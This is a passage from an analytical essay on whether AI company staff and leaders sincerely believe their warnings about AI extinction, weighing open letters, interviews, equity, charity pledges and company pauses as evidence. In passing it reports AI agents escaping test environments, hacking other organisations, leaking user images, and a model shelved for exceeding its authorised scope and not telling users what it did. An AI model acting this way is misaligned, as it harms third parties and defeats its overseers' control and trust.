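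Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted a less dramatic statement hours before Coxon resigned. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Because he wrote first, he can't have been following Coxon. He also described changing his mind while employed there, which selection in hiring can't explain.

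One plausible cause of such a change was an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Nine people told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind then met to discuss what to do. If evidence shapes beliefs, concern should rise at several companies at about the same time after an event like this, and it apparently did. The worried staff were also talking to each other, so some of the increase may have come from social influence.

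### Colleagues who were not persuaded

The BBC found current and former staff who thought the warnings were silly. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, says that several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind were sceptical, and some answered "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They objected that talk of extinction often rests on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because he gave so little detail. Coxon had said that AI agents might make and use biological weapons, but didn't explain how.

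Taken literally, Coxon's claim is that everyone who builds AI shares the fear, and these answers refute it. They contradict Hubinger less directly than they seem to. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Someone who puts the chance at 10% doesn't think it inevitable either. Fraser may well put the chance far below 10%, but his quoted objection would hold even at 40%.

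Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding the AI safety research company Sampura Research in the summer of 2026, gave an explanation for the mockery that supports part of Coxon's account. He said that people had talked about the idea for years, and that staff of AI companies hadn't suddenly started thinking the previous week that AI would kill everyone. Some of the laughter may therefore have been at the public for being surprised. Jain also thought there were real risks to prevent, such as users and hackers getting round a model's safeguards.

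The BBC's sceptics are no more representative than Coxon's supporters. There are tens of thousands of staff, so a reporter looking for sceptics will find some, as will a campaigner looking for frightened people.

### Twelve interviews out of twenty-two

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, sought out worried people to interview. In late September it published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on the site frominside.ai. According to Smartmania's summary of the site's own account, Palisade approached people through its contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and so far published 12, and it states that the sample is not representative.

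The number of interviews is weak evidence of how common fear of extinction is among staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have about 26,000 staff between them. If only 1% were frightened of extinction, that would be 260 people, nearly 12 times as many as Palisade recorded, and if half were, it would be 13,000. Palisade could have made the same videos in either case.

The interviews are better evidence about what individual speakers think. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Irving's odds are nine times Nanda's minimum. Two people who both appear as worried insiders can therefore disagree a great deal about the risk, which a viewer who only counts the worried insiders would miss.

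Several speakers told Palisade that their concern was sincere and not marketing, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong, a DeepMind researcher, told viewers they should definitely distrust what she says, because the lab pays her.

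The advice is good, but it leaves open which way viewers should correct. They should think the danger is greater than she admits if Google's money makes her play it down, but smaller than she suggests if the money makes her exaggerate how powerful the technology is. Her candour makes her seem more honest, and it is probably some evidence that she is. But disputants in the lawsuit experiments who heard about their bias remained just as biased, so her awareness of the problem doesn't show that she has escaped it.

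### Counting signatures

An open letter can include far more staff than a small sample, but the number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. Over a thousand staff of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* within a day of its publication on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, should that become necessary. Like most news coverage, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the total.

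Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |

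So about 90% of Anthropic's staff and 97% of OpenAI's had not signed. The figure for DeepMind is probably too high, because Trask seems to have divided signatures from all of Google by DeepMind's staff alone. A copy of the list of signatories by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, gives the employer as "Google" and includes at least one person from Google Cloud.

Some people will have signed after he counted. The total rose about 17%, from 1,134 in akrolsmir's copy to the 1,324 that Willison later quoted. If Anthropic's signatures grew at the same rate, they still came to only about 11% of its staff.

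Staff who didn't sign weren't necessarily unconcerned, as many will have been on holiday, missed the message or disliked open letters. Which staff to count also depends on the question. A recruiter and an account executive signed for Anthropic, so the letter was open to all staff, but an outsider may care more about the people who train and test models. If, for example, Anthropic had 1,500 of those and 400 of them signed, their share would be 27%. Zvi notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, which suggests that the organisers concentrated on them.

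The difference between companies is also hard to interpret. Staff at Anthropic were about three times as likely to sign as staff at OpenAI. This could be because worried people choose Anthropic, or because more of Anthropic's staff heard about the letter in time. For example, if 60% of Anthropic's staff heard in time, compared with 20% of OpenAI's, then about one in six of those who heard would have signed at each company, and the difference in how many heard would explain the whole gap.

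Signing also carried little risk, especially at Anthropic. Its chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, and the company said it supported the petition. OpenAI endorsed the petition too, and its chief scientist signed it. Employees at either company could therefore sign without defying their leaders. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared strangers on the internet more than their managers, but they evidently saw some risk in being named.

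The wording is a more serious problem because the letter never mentions extinction. It describes a real risk that AI's abilities will grow beyond "our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems. Zvi praised the letter for letting people sign without committing to any particular view of the danger, and Nate Soares of MIRI complained about the same thing. He suspected that the public would take the request for time to "address emerging risks" to be about hacking incidents, while some signatories meant machines that wipe out humanity.

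Signatories gave very different reasons in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, presumably the "leogao" who guessed that most of his colleagues don't take extinction seriously, wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to a future shared with many superintelligences. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Zvi concludes that the letter unmistakably shows that many staff are terrified. The comments show that some are, but a signature alone could reflect any of these views.

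The same thing happened with an earlier letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT then contacted the first hundred signatories to ask why they had signed. Relatively few of those who replied were worried about a threat to humanity, although newspapers had treated the letter as a warning of one. If a letter that openly raised this risk attracted signatures for other reasons, a letter that asks for policy tools probably attracted even more of them.

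### What researchers say off the record

People who sign a letter or appear in a video know that their employer may see it. The journalist Jasmine Sun removed that pressure by interviewing researchers at frontier AI companies off the record, for about an hour each. They included friends, acquaintances and strangers. She described what they told her to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned.

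Sun asked what advice they would give to an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics or views on AI, said they had no idea. They expected AI to destroy many jobs within a few years and thought it was a frightening time to be young.

The consensus Sun found was about jobs. In Qureshi's summary, many AI researchers expect mass job losses and some see a chance that AI will kill everyone. "Some" is a much weaker claim than Coxon's. Sun's interviews don't refute Coxon, because a question about a teenager's prospects naturally leads people to talk about careers. But they also don't suggest that everyone in these companies privately dreads extinction.

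Sun also asked staff why they carry on. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. Others think the technology is coming whatever they do. Some want to secure their own future in case AI divides society into owners and a "permanent underclass". A few don't mind if machines take over from humans. One man told her he worried about the "monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the companies.

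People rarely invent a selfish motive for themselves, though anyone might claim to be building AI for the good of humanity. Those who admitted they were trying to stay out of an underclass were therefore probably telling the truth about at least part of their reasons. A company's press office would be unlikely to volunteer that answer, and it seems unlikely to come up in one of Palisade's videos.

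Because the interviews were confidential, nobody else can check the results. Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed or how many mentioned each motive. Her friends are also unlikely to be typical of the industry, and someone who talks to a journalist for an hour may want to seem interesting, even in confidence.

### Do people know why they believe it?

A sincere explanation can still be mistaken. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents knew that working for a buyer had lowered their valuations, but underestimated the effect by a factor of more than 30. AI company staff face the same problem when they judge how much their salary or friends have influenced them, and that influence has had years to build up.

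Explaining why he left, Coxon told an interviewer that it had been a "continuous process of realisation" that he was not happy with how things were going, according to NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species*. That sounds like an honest description of how people usually leave jobs. It also makes it hard, perhaps even for him, to say how much of his decision was due to arguments about superintelligence and how much to what he saw at work or to friends who had left.

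People who stay have explanations too. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. That may be true, but believing that his work reduces the risk lets him keep an interesting, well-paid job with a clear conscience, so he would have reason to believe it even if it were false. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the videos, had similar worries but left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

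Nanda could test such explanations by writing down in advance what would convince him that his work was not reducing the risk, such as DeepMind releasing three models in a row against his team's advice. If that happened and he stayed for some new reason, an outsider could infer that his original reason had not been keeping him there, whereas if he left, the original reason probably had been why he stayed until then. An outsider would learn more from either result than from asking him again how he feels.

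### Who gets heard

Several pressures keep worried staff quiet, and the simplest is loyalty. Someone who thinks her colleagues are decent people doing their best, as Hubinger said of Anthropic, will not want to embarrass them just before the company sells shares to the public.

Contracts can have the same effect. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Some departing staff also stood to lose money if they spoke.

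Fear of looking foolish may also keep worried staff quiet. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" has become one of the lowest-status labels in Silicon Valley, used for the kind of person who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Palisade's interviewees said that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. If these accounts are right, more staff are worried than appear to be. Sun thinks technical safety researchers are better protected from the stigma, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. This protection may be one reason so many of the people who speak out come from safety teams.

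When staff speak publicly, the most alarming statements get the most attention. Coxon was a little-known member of staff, yet his post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that others had said much the same before him. Zeteo's screenshots show the view counts for two of the replies. Hubinger's reply, which said AI could kill all humans, had 40.2 million views. Three hours after it, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but saw many ways for things to go badly. His reply had 506,000 views, about one-eightieth as many. Hubinger is more senior and replied sooner, which must explain some of the difference. Whatever the reason, someone following the story on X was far more likely to see the confident claim than the uncertain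 one.

Quitting in public also brings approval from people whose opinion matters to many safety researchers. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants more staff to object loudly, and sometimes to resign and speak out. He works for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to get into the field. This approval doesn't make anyone who resigns insincere, and Wiblin may be right that such protests make companies behave better. But a researcher who leaves with a warning can now expect a much more sympathetic audience, and perhaps a next job, than one who leaves because she has decided the danger was overblown.

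The public can also mistake a resignation for a warning of extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after Coxon, said that he was joining a parade of former colleagues, and criticised OpenAI's safety culture. But according to Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson is not that worried about existential risk, so it would be wrong to count his resignation as support for Coxon's view.

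Zvi describes the events after Coxon's resignation as a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they had been hiding once they see that others share it. In a different kind of cascade, people adopt an opinion because it has suddenly become popular. Outsiders can't easily distinguish the two without a record of what people thought beforehand. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the July letter, so they were already concerned about the pace of AI before September, but the letter doesn't show what either thought about extinction at the time.

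An anonymous survey of staff would avoid some of these pressures. AIWI, which works on disclosure by AI insiders, has invited employees of six companies to answer one about their concerns and how their employers handle risk, and plans to publish a report. Anonymity eases the pressures of loyalty and stigma, but people who choose to answer a survey about raising concerns are likely to have concerns themselves. An AI company could get a more representative sample by letting an outside pollster survey 300 employees chosen at random from its payroll, promise them confidentiality and publish the response rate with the answers. If all 300 replied, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, and the survey would be a better guide than resignations to how many staff fear extinction.

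## What staff and companies give up for their stated beliefs

Most staff lose very little by saying that AI may kill everyone, so someone who doesn't believe it could say it too. Outsiders get better evidence of belief when someone gives up money, time or power that a person faking the belief would have kept.

### When a sacrifice reveals a belief

The theory of costly signals comes from economics. In 1973 Michael Spence used it to explain why employers might prefer graduates even if students learned nothing useful at university. If able students find it easier to get a degree, the people who have degrees will mostly be the able ones.

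A sacrifice separates believers from pretenders in the same way, provided that:

benefit to a believer > cost to a believer

benefit to a pretender < cost to a pretender

Suppose a researcher can warn the public about AI only if she quits her job and gives up her shares. If she believes the warning, being able to give it is worth $1.5 million to her. If she is only pretending to believe it, she wants just the attention and perhaps a better job, which are worth $300,000 to her.

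| Value of the shares | A believer | A pretender | What an outsider learns if she quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Quits | Quits | Nothing |
| $1 million | Quits | Stays | She believes it |
| $3 million | Stays | Stays | (Nobody quits) |

This assumes that believers and pretenders value the shares equally, but someone who expects a catastrophe soon has less use for money that arrives later. If the believer can't sell for five years and sees a 40% chance that everyone will be dead by then, shares priced at $1 million are worth only $600,000 to her. If she and the pretender would both pay $700,000 for the freedom to speak, she quits and the pretender stays, purely because they disagree about the danger. Her resignation is excellent evidence of her belief, but she values what she gave up at $600,000, less than the $1 million that newspapers will report.

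For many worried staff this discount is small, since a 10% chance of extinction before the shares can be sold lowers their value by only a tenth. The belief can also make shares more attractive, because people who think AI could kill everyone usually think it will be hugely valuable if it doesn't. If the believer expects her shares to triple in value provided humanity survives, they are worth $1.8 million to her. She will then stay, and an outsider may wrongly conclude that she never meant what she said.

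Even sincere people rarely make large sacrifices, so not making one is only weak evidence that someone is insincere. Suppose 5% of sincere staff and 0.5% of insincere staff would make a particular sacrifice to quit. A resignation would then multiply the odds that a person is sincere by ten, while staying would lower them by only about 5%.

### What bankers did with their own homes

After the American housing crash, many people suspected that the bankers who turned mortgages into securities had seen it coming and kept selling anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at the bankers' own homes. A banker who expected a crash could still earn a bonus from mortgages, but he would have little reason to buy a second house.

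Cheng and colleagues took names from the registration list for the securitisation industry's main conference in early 2006 and used public records to trace the homes of 400 mid-level managers. They compared the managers with 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law and 400 analysts who followed large companies outside house-building. The analysts worked for similar firms and also did well in the boom, which made it easier to separate the effects of beliefs about housing from the effects of having more money.

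If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold more homes than the others between 2004 and 2006, or at least bought fewer. The table shows the sum of the annual rates for those three years.

| Per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an extra home or moved to a more expensive one | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 9 | 13 | 11 |

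The managers did the opposite of what people expecting a crash would do. Most of the yearly differences between managers and analysts could be due to chance, but the gap in their purchases in 2005 was too large to be. By 2010, the managers had also lost money by trading homes instead of keeping the ones they owned in 2000, and on this measure they did about 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers whose firms issued mortgage securities did worse than those whose firms invested in them, although critics would most suspect the issuers' managers of having foreseen the crash.

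Cheng and colleagues considered whether the managers bought more because they were richer. Among those who bought homes, the managers' average income was 37% higher in the boom than before it, and the analysts' was 16% higher. But a manager who expected his industry to collapse should have treated his bonus as temporary and bought a modest home for his income, and there was no clear sign that managers did this. They might have bet against housing in ways that property records don't show, though this was difficult for a private person.

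So the managers were probably sincere, and they were wrong despite having better data than almost anyone else. In Cheng and colleagues' 2012 draft, lawyers who specialised in property made better decisions about their own homes than the managers did. These lawyers also understood the market, but their employers didn't securitise mortgages.

This test is hard to repeat for AI, because selling shares would protect nobody from extinction. Zvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Fear of extinction therefore gives an investor no reason to prefer the safer bonds, and owning shares doesn't show that he is unworried. Loyalty also affects whether people hold their employer's shares, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues studied homes instead.

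Pension savings might be a better test. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has little reason to lock money away until she is 60, so researchers could compare the pension savings of AI staff with those of equally paid engineers elsewhere. But people who expect AI to make everyone rich would save less too, so low savings could show that staff sincerely expect enormous change, but not that they fear it.

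### The OpenAI exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time AGI arrived. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. A Vox journalist quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* found that the agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who didn't sign within 60 days could lose equity they had already earned.

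Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth, which would leave them with the other 15%.

OpenAI eventually dropped the threat. After Vox reported on the agreement in May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but he admitted that the exit documents had included a provision for doing so. OpenAI then told former staff that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A spokesperson quoted by NBC Los Angeles said the company was "incredibly sorry" that it was only now changing the language. Kokotajlo therefore kept any equity that had vested, but his refusal to sign is no weaker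 as evidence, because he expected to lose the equity when he refused.

Kokotajlo's refusal also brought him rewards. People who worry about AI praised him, and some discussed raising money to replace part of what he had lost. One argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement should probably be ruled out of leading jobs in AI safety, which would make refusing a good career move for some people. Kokotajlo seems unlikely to have refused for the sake of his career, since he wrote that he was a bit scared of media attention, didn't yet know what he wanted to say, and wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it.

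Kokotajlo's refusal is very strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI and wanted to be free to say so. It is weaker evidence about how likely he thought extinction was, since a person who gave it 5% and a person who gave it 70% could both have refused. Even someone who thought AI was harmless might have refused if he hated the idea of being silenced.

The agreement also made the silence of other former staff uninformative. Suppose 100 staff leave and 40 have serious complaints. If 38 of the 40 sign to keep their equity, the public hears from two critics and may assume the other 98 were happy. Since OpenAI lifted the ban for most former staff, their silence has been better evidence that they have few complaints, though they still can't disclose confidential information.

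### A sceptic with shares he can't sell

Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, is a useful comparison because, unlike many worried staff, he doubts that AI systems will start improving themselves. He thinks the models lack "research taste", meaning that they are bad at proposing experiments and at seeing which results matter.

Ho also posted that frontier AI companies are overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell shares when they could. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho held about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, which he couldn't sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. He thought the valuation could plausibly fall by half, which would cost him about $350,000.

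His posts talked down his own shares, but they cost him very little. Even if they had lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, he would have lost only $7,000. They also drew attention to his new company, which sells training data for the kind of judgement he says the models lack. He couldn't sell the shares, so keeping them doesn't show that he secretly expected them to rise.

His decision to start that company is better evidence that he is sincere. If AI systems soon learned to improve themselves without such data, he would have little to sell. Someone who privately expected that would be unlikely to leave OpenAI and risk his career on the company.

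### Taking shares in a company you fear

Joe Carlsmith, who spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made what looks like the opposite choice to Kokotajlo's. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He wrote in the same post that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He took the job because he thought that Anthropic was probably doing more good than harm, and that his own work there could help even if it wasn't.

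A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity, and argued that someone whose work might show that a model is unsafe should make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune by reaching that conclusion. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it. He decided to accept it for now. He said he might give much of it away, but he also wanted security, career freedom, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value, and said he might give them up later.

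An outsider can infer almost nothing about whether Carlsmith means his warnings from his taking the shares. Nearly anyone would take them, and even someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction would still expect an 80% chance of being able to use the money. He had been writing about the danger for years before Anthropic offered him anything, which is more informative because it means the shares can't have caused his worry.

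They could still change his opinion of Anthropic. Outsiders will be able to check whether they do, because he published his views just before he started. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at the company, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. If he later comes to agree with his colleagues on both points, they may have persuaded him with good arguments, or the job may have worn him down. It would be easier to tell which if he could name the evidence that changed his mind, and if that evidence also persuaded people who owned no shares.

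An Anthropic employee in the discussion doubted that equity was the main source of bias. They had never noticed themselves thinking about the share price when arguing internally for measures that would cost the company money, and they expected friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job to cause much more bias. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The experiment on company valuations supports both points, since agents paid a flat fee were also biased and all the agents greatly underestimated their own bias.

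Some readers thought that owning shares could make a warning more credible, because the speaker would be arguing against their own interest. That works only if listeners know the speaker's interest. Inside Anthropic, everybody understands that delaying a model could cost them money, so they have reason to listen to a shareholder who asks for a delay. Many people outside believe that talk of extinction is good for business, so the speaker's shares make them suspicious of the warning.

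Altman's case suggests that equity isn't the main reason AI leaders keep building. Fortune (2026) reports that he owns no equity in OpenAI and took a salary of $76,001 in 2024. If equity were what mattered, he should be much more willing to stop than Dario Amodei, who has a large stake in Anthropic. Yet both have called for a slower pace and kept building. But Altman was already rich, and running OpenAI brings him power and fame that he would lose if it closed.

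### Does a pledge to charity remove the bias?

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Many employees have also pledged to donate, and the company matches their donations. According to one employee, the company gives three dollars for each dollar donated by relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for each dollar donated by later staff, on up to a quarter.

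An employee who pledges shares to charity may still have an interest in the share price, depending on how much she cares about the charities. An early employee might have shares worth $40 million, roughly the average stake at the listing. Before she pledges, a 10% fall in the price would cost her $4 million. If she pledges half her shares and the company adds $60 million in shares of its own, the same fall would cost her $2 million and her charities $8 million. If she values a dollar for the charities a quarter as much as a dollar of her own, she has as much reason as before to protect the price. People who give away half their wealth probably care about their causes more than that, so a generously matched pledge could increase the bias.

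Giving up the shares might not help either. The Anthropic employee pointed out that colleagues had pledged vast sums to similar causes, so someone who cared about those causes would want the company to prosper even if she owned no shares. This seems right, and staff at a charity that hopes for donations from Anthropic's employees have a similar reason to want the company's shares to rise.

A founder has more at stake. If she has $10 billion and gives away 80%, she keeps $2 billion, and a decision that lowered the company's value by a tenth would still cost her $200 million. Donating equity also doesn't remove conflicts of interest that come from personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to a company's president, whether or not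 she owned part of it.

Karnofsky also noted that the equity carried important voting rights, so giving it all away could affect who controlled Anthropic. That reason has been weaker since the company prepared to list its shares. According to Zvi, the founders together control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues, so they can give away most of their money and stay in charge. Another class of shares gives employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity, so pledging brings them some influence over the company as well as a good reputation.

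The pledges are a poor test of belief. The founders will give up a lot of money if they keep them, but Daniela Amodei's wasn't legally binding when Karnofsky described it. Billionaires who have never worried about AI also promise to give away their fortunes. Someone who expected extinction within a few years would give up especially little by promising to donate money later.

How soon staff donate might reveal more about their beliefs. One reader complained that there is no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends before you spend the money. The Anthropic employee believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier share sales to buy more of their stock options, so they could give more later. They could have done this even if they thought extinction was fairly likely. If the shares would triple in value but there is a 30% chance that everyone dies first, each dollar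 kept back is worth $2.10 on average. Waiting is then better unless a dollar spent now does more than 2.1 times as much good as a dollar spent later, which it might if the next few years decide how dangerous AI becomes.

A better way to study the effect of shares would be to assign them at random. Carlsmith discussed paying safety staff cash of equal value instead of shares. If an AI company paid a randomly chosen half of its safety reviewers this way, it could see whether they recommended delays more often than the half with shares. If they didn't, critics could worry less about shares and more about friendship and status.

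### Refusals, pauses and withheld models

A company can make sacrifices too, though it has no single belief about the danger. A sacrifice is evidence that its leaders believe in the danger only if leaders who privately dismissed it would have been less likely to make the same decision.

In 2026 Anthropic refused military contract terms that would have let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That summer it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its agents broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

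OpenAI made its most visible sacrifices in September. It paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped a secure environment and reached the internet, and it decided not to resume training that agent's model, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Altman said that, for safety reasons, OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and he called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable".

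| Decision | What it cost | What the company may have gained | Would leaders who dismissed extinction have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses military terms | Government business | Goodwill from staff and customers | Yes, if they objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pause training | Time, while rivals catch up | Fewer break-ins to apologise for | Probably, after their agents had escaped |
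| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | No customers harmed by an agent that exceeds its orders | Probably |
| OpenAI delays its listing | New capital, and a chance for staff to sell shares | A chance to wait for a calmer market | Possibly, since chip shares had fallen 29% in five weeks that summer |

OpenAI had ordinary reasons to be careful. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face and broken into Australian government websites, and it had just admitted that they had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Incidents like these would make a company careful even if it didn't believe AI could end the world.

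Leaders who did fear extinction would have had the same reasons to pause, plus that fear. Suppose that 90% of them would have paused, compared with 60% of leaders who thought extinction was nonsense. The pause then multiplies the odds that OpenAI's leaders are sincere by 1.5, which is some evidence but shouldn't persuade a doubter.

The evidence that a company's leaders believe their own warnings would be much stronger if the company held back a model only because it could speed up the development of superintelligence, even though the model obeyed its users, did not break into computer systems and had customers waiting for it. Leaders who did not believe the warnings would have no reason to do this unless they expected the publicity to be worth more than the lost sales.

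### Calling for a slowdown and releasing models

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier of AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The company says in the draft prospectus for its listing that new models drive revenue and that a continuous series of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

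Critics can fairly call this convenient, but it isn't necessarily hypocritical. Suppose Amodei thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if every company races, 9.5% if only Anthropic stops, and 5% if they all slow down. He could sincerely want a general slowdown and still think that stopping alone would sacrifice his company for a very small reduction in risk. Anthropic had also presumably almost finished Opus 5.5 when the essay appeared, since ten days is a short time in a model's development.

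But a pretender would have behaved the same way. He could ask everyone to slow down, expect nobody to agree, and keep releasing models while being seen as responsible. So the essay is weak evidence that Amodei is sincere, and the release is weak evidence that he isn't.

The essay looked expensive at first. The Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in market value on 14 and 15 September, as traders worried that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Frightening investors was especially risky for a company about to sell shares to the public. But Hindustan Times reports that shares recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that a slower pace wouldn't mean their companies would invest less, and as investors grew excited about a new product from Meta. By reassuring investors, the two men removed much of the financial risk of calling for slower development, so outsiders could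 learn much less from the call.

Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic did commit to one part of the plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Zvi reads its prospectus as saying that the rest of the plan must happen across the industry. The commitment is better evidence than the essay that Anthropic's leaders take safety seriously, because leaders who didn't would risk being found out. How much better depends on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish bad news. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, complained that the companies are drawing up their own auditing standards.

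A binding conditional promise would reveal more about whether a company's leaders want a slowdown. Anthropic, for example, could sign a contract to stop training larger models for six months if OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the same contract, with a heavy financial penalty for breaking it. Leaders who wanted a slowdown but feared being left behind would lose little by signing, while those only pretending to want one would hesitate because their rivals might sign too, and they would then have to stop.

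### A dropped promise and a small budget

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument supports the change. If Anthropic stopped while its rivals were level with it, the rivals would carry on, and the people most worried about safety would have less influence over the most powerful models. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, has said that if it were unclear whether a model was dangerous, his decision would depend on whether a pause could persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh at it and continue the race.

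But this argument was available when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause under dangerous conditions requires no sacrifice until those conditions arrive, so it is tested only then. Anthropic withdrew its promise as models were becoming more dangerous and a pause more expensive. If half of sincere leaders would have done this, compared with nine in ten insincere ones, the withdrawal nearly halves the odds that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. Those figures are guesses, but the withdrawal is clearly evidence against their sincerity. Outsiders should also give less weight to any similar promise that a company can cancel by itself.

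Critics also point to how little of its computing power Anthropic uses for safety. Hindustan Times reports that in September the company said roughly 6% of its research computing went to safety, based on a single week in July. That sounds very low given that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% and thinks there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

The figure is hard to interpret because it covers only one week and measures computing power rather than staff. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, while a researcher who studies how a model reasons may need much less, so a company could put a quarter of its scientists on safety and still report 6%. Some of that safety work would also be worth doing for commercial reasons alone, because customers want reliable models.

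Anthropic's explanation is that safety research is expensive, that its returns are unclear, and that the company must divide limited funds among safety, computing power and staff. Those funds were limited relative to its commitments. By the end of June it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, most of it presumably not for safety.

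It would be more useful to know whether safety researchers got more computing power when they asked for it. If they already had all they could use, 6% might be enough. If Anthropic turned down good safety experiments to make room for training the next model, its leaders valued that model more than the experiments, whatever they had written about extinction. The company could publish how much computing power its safety teams requested and received each quarter.

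## Comparing what organisations tell different audiences

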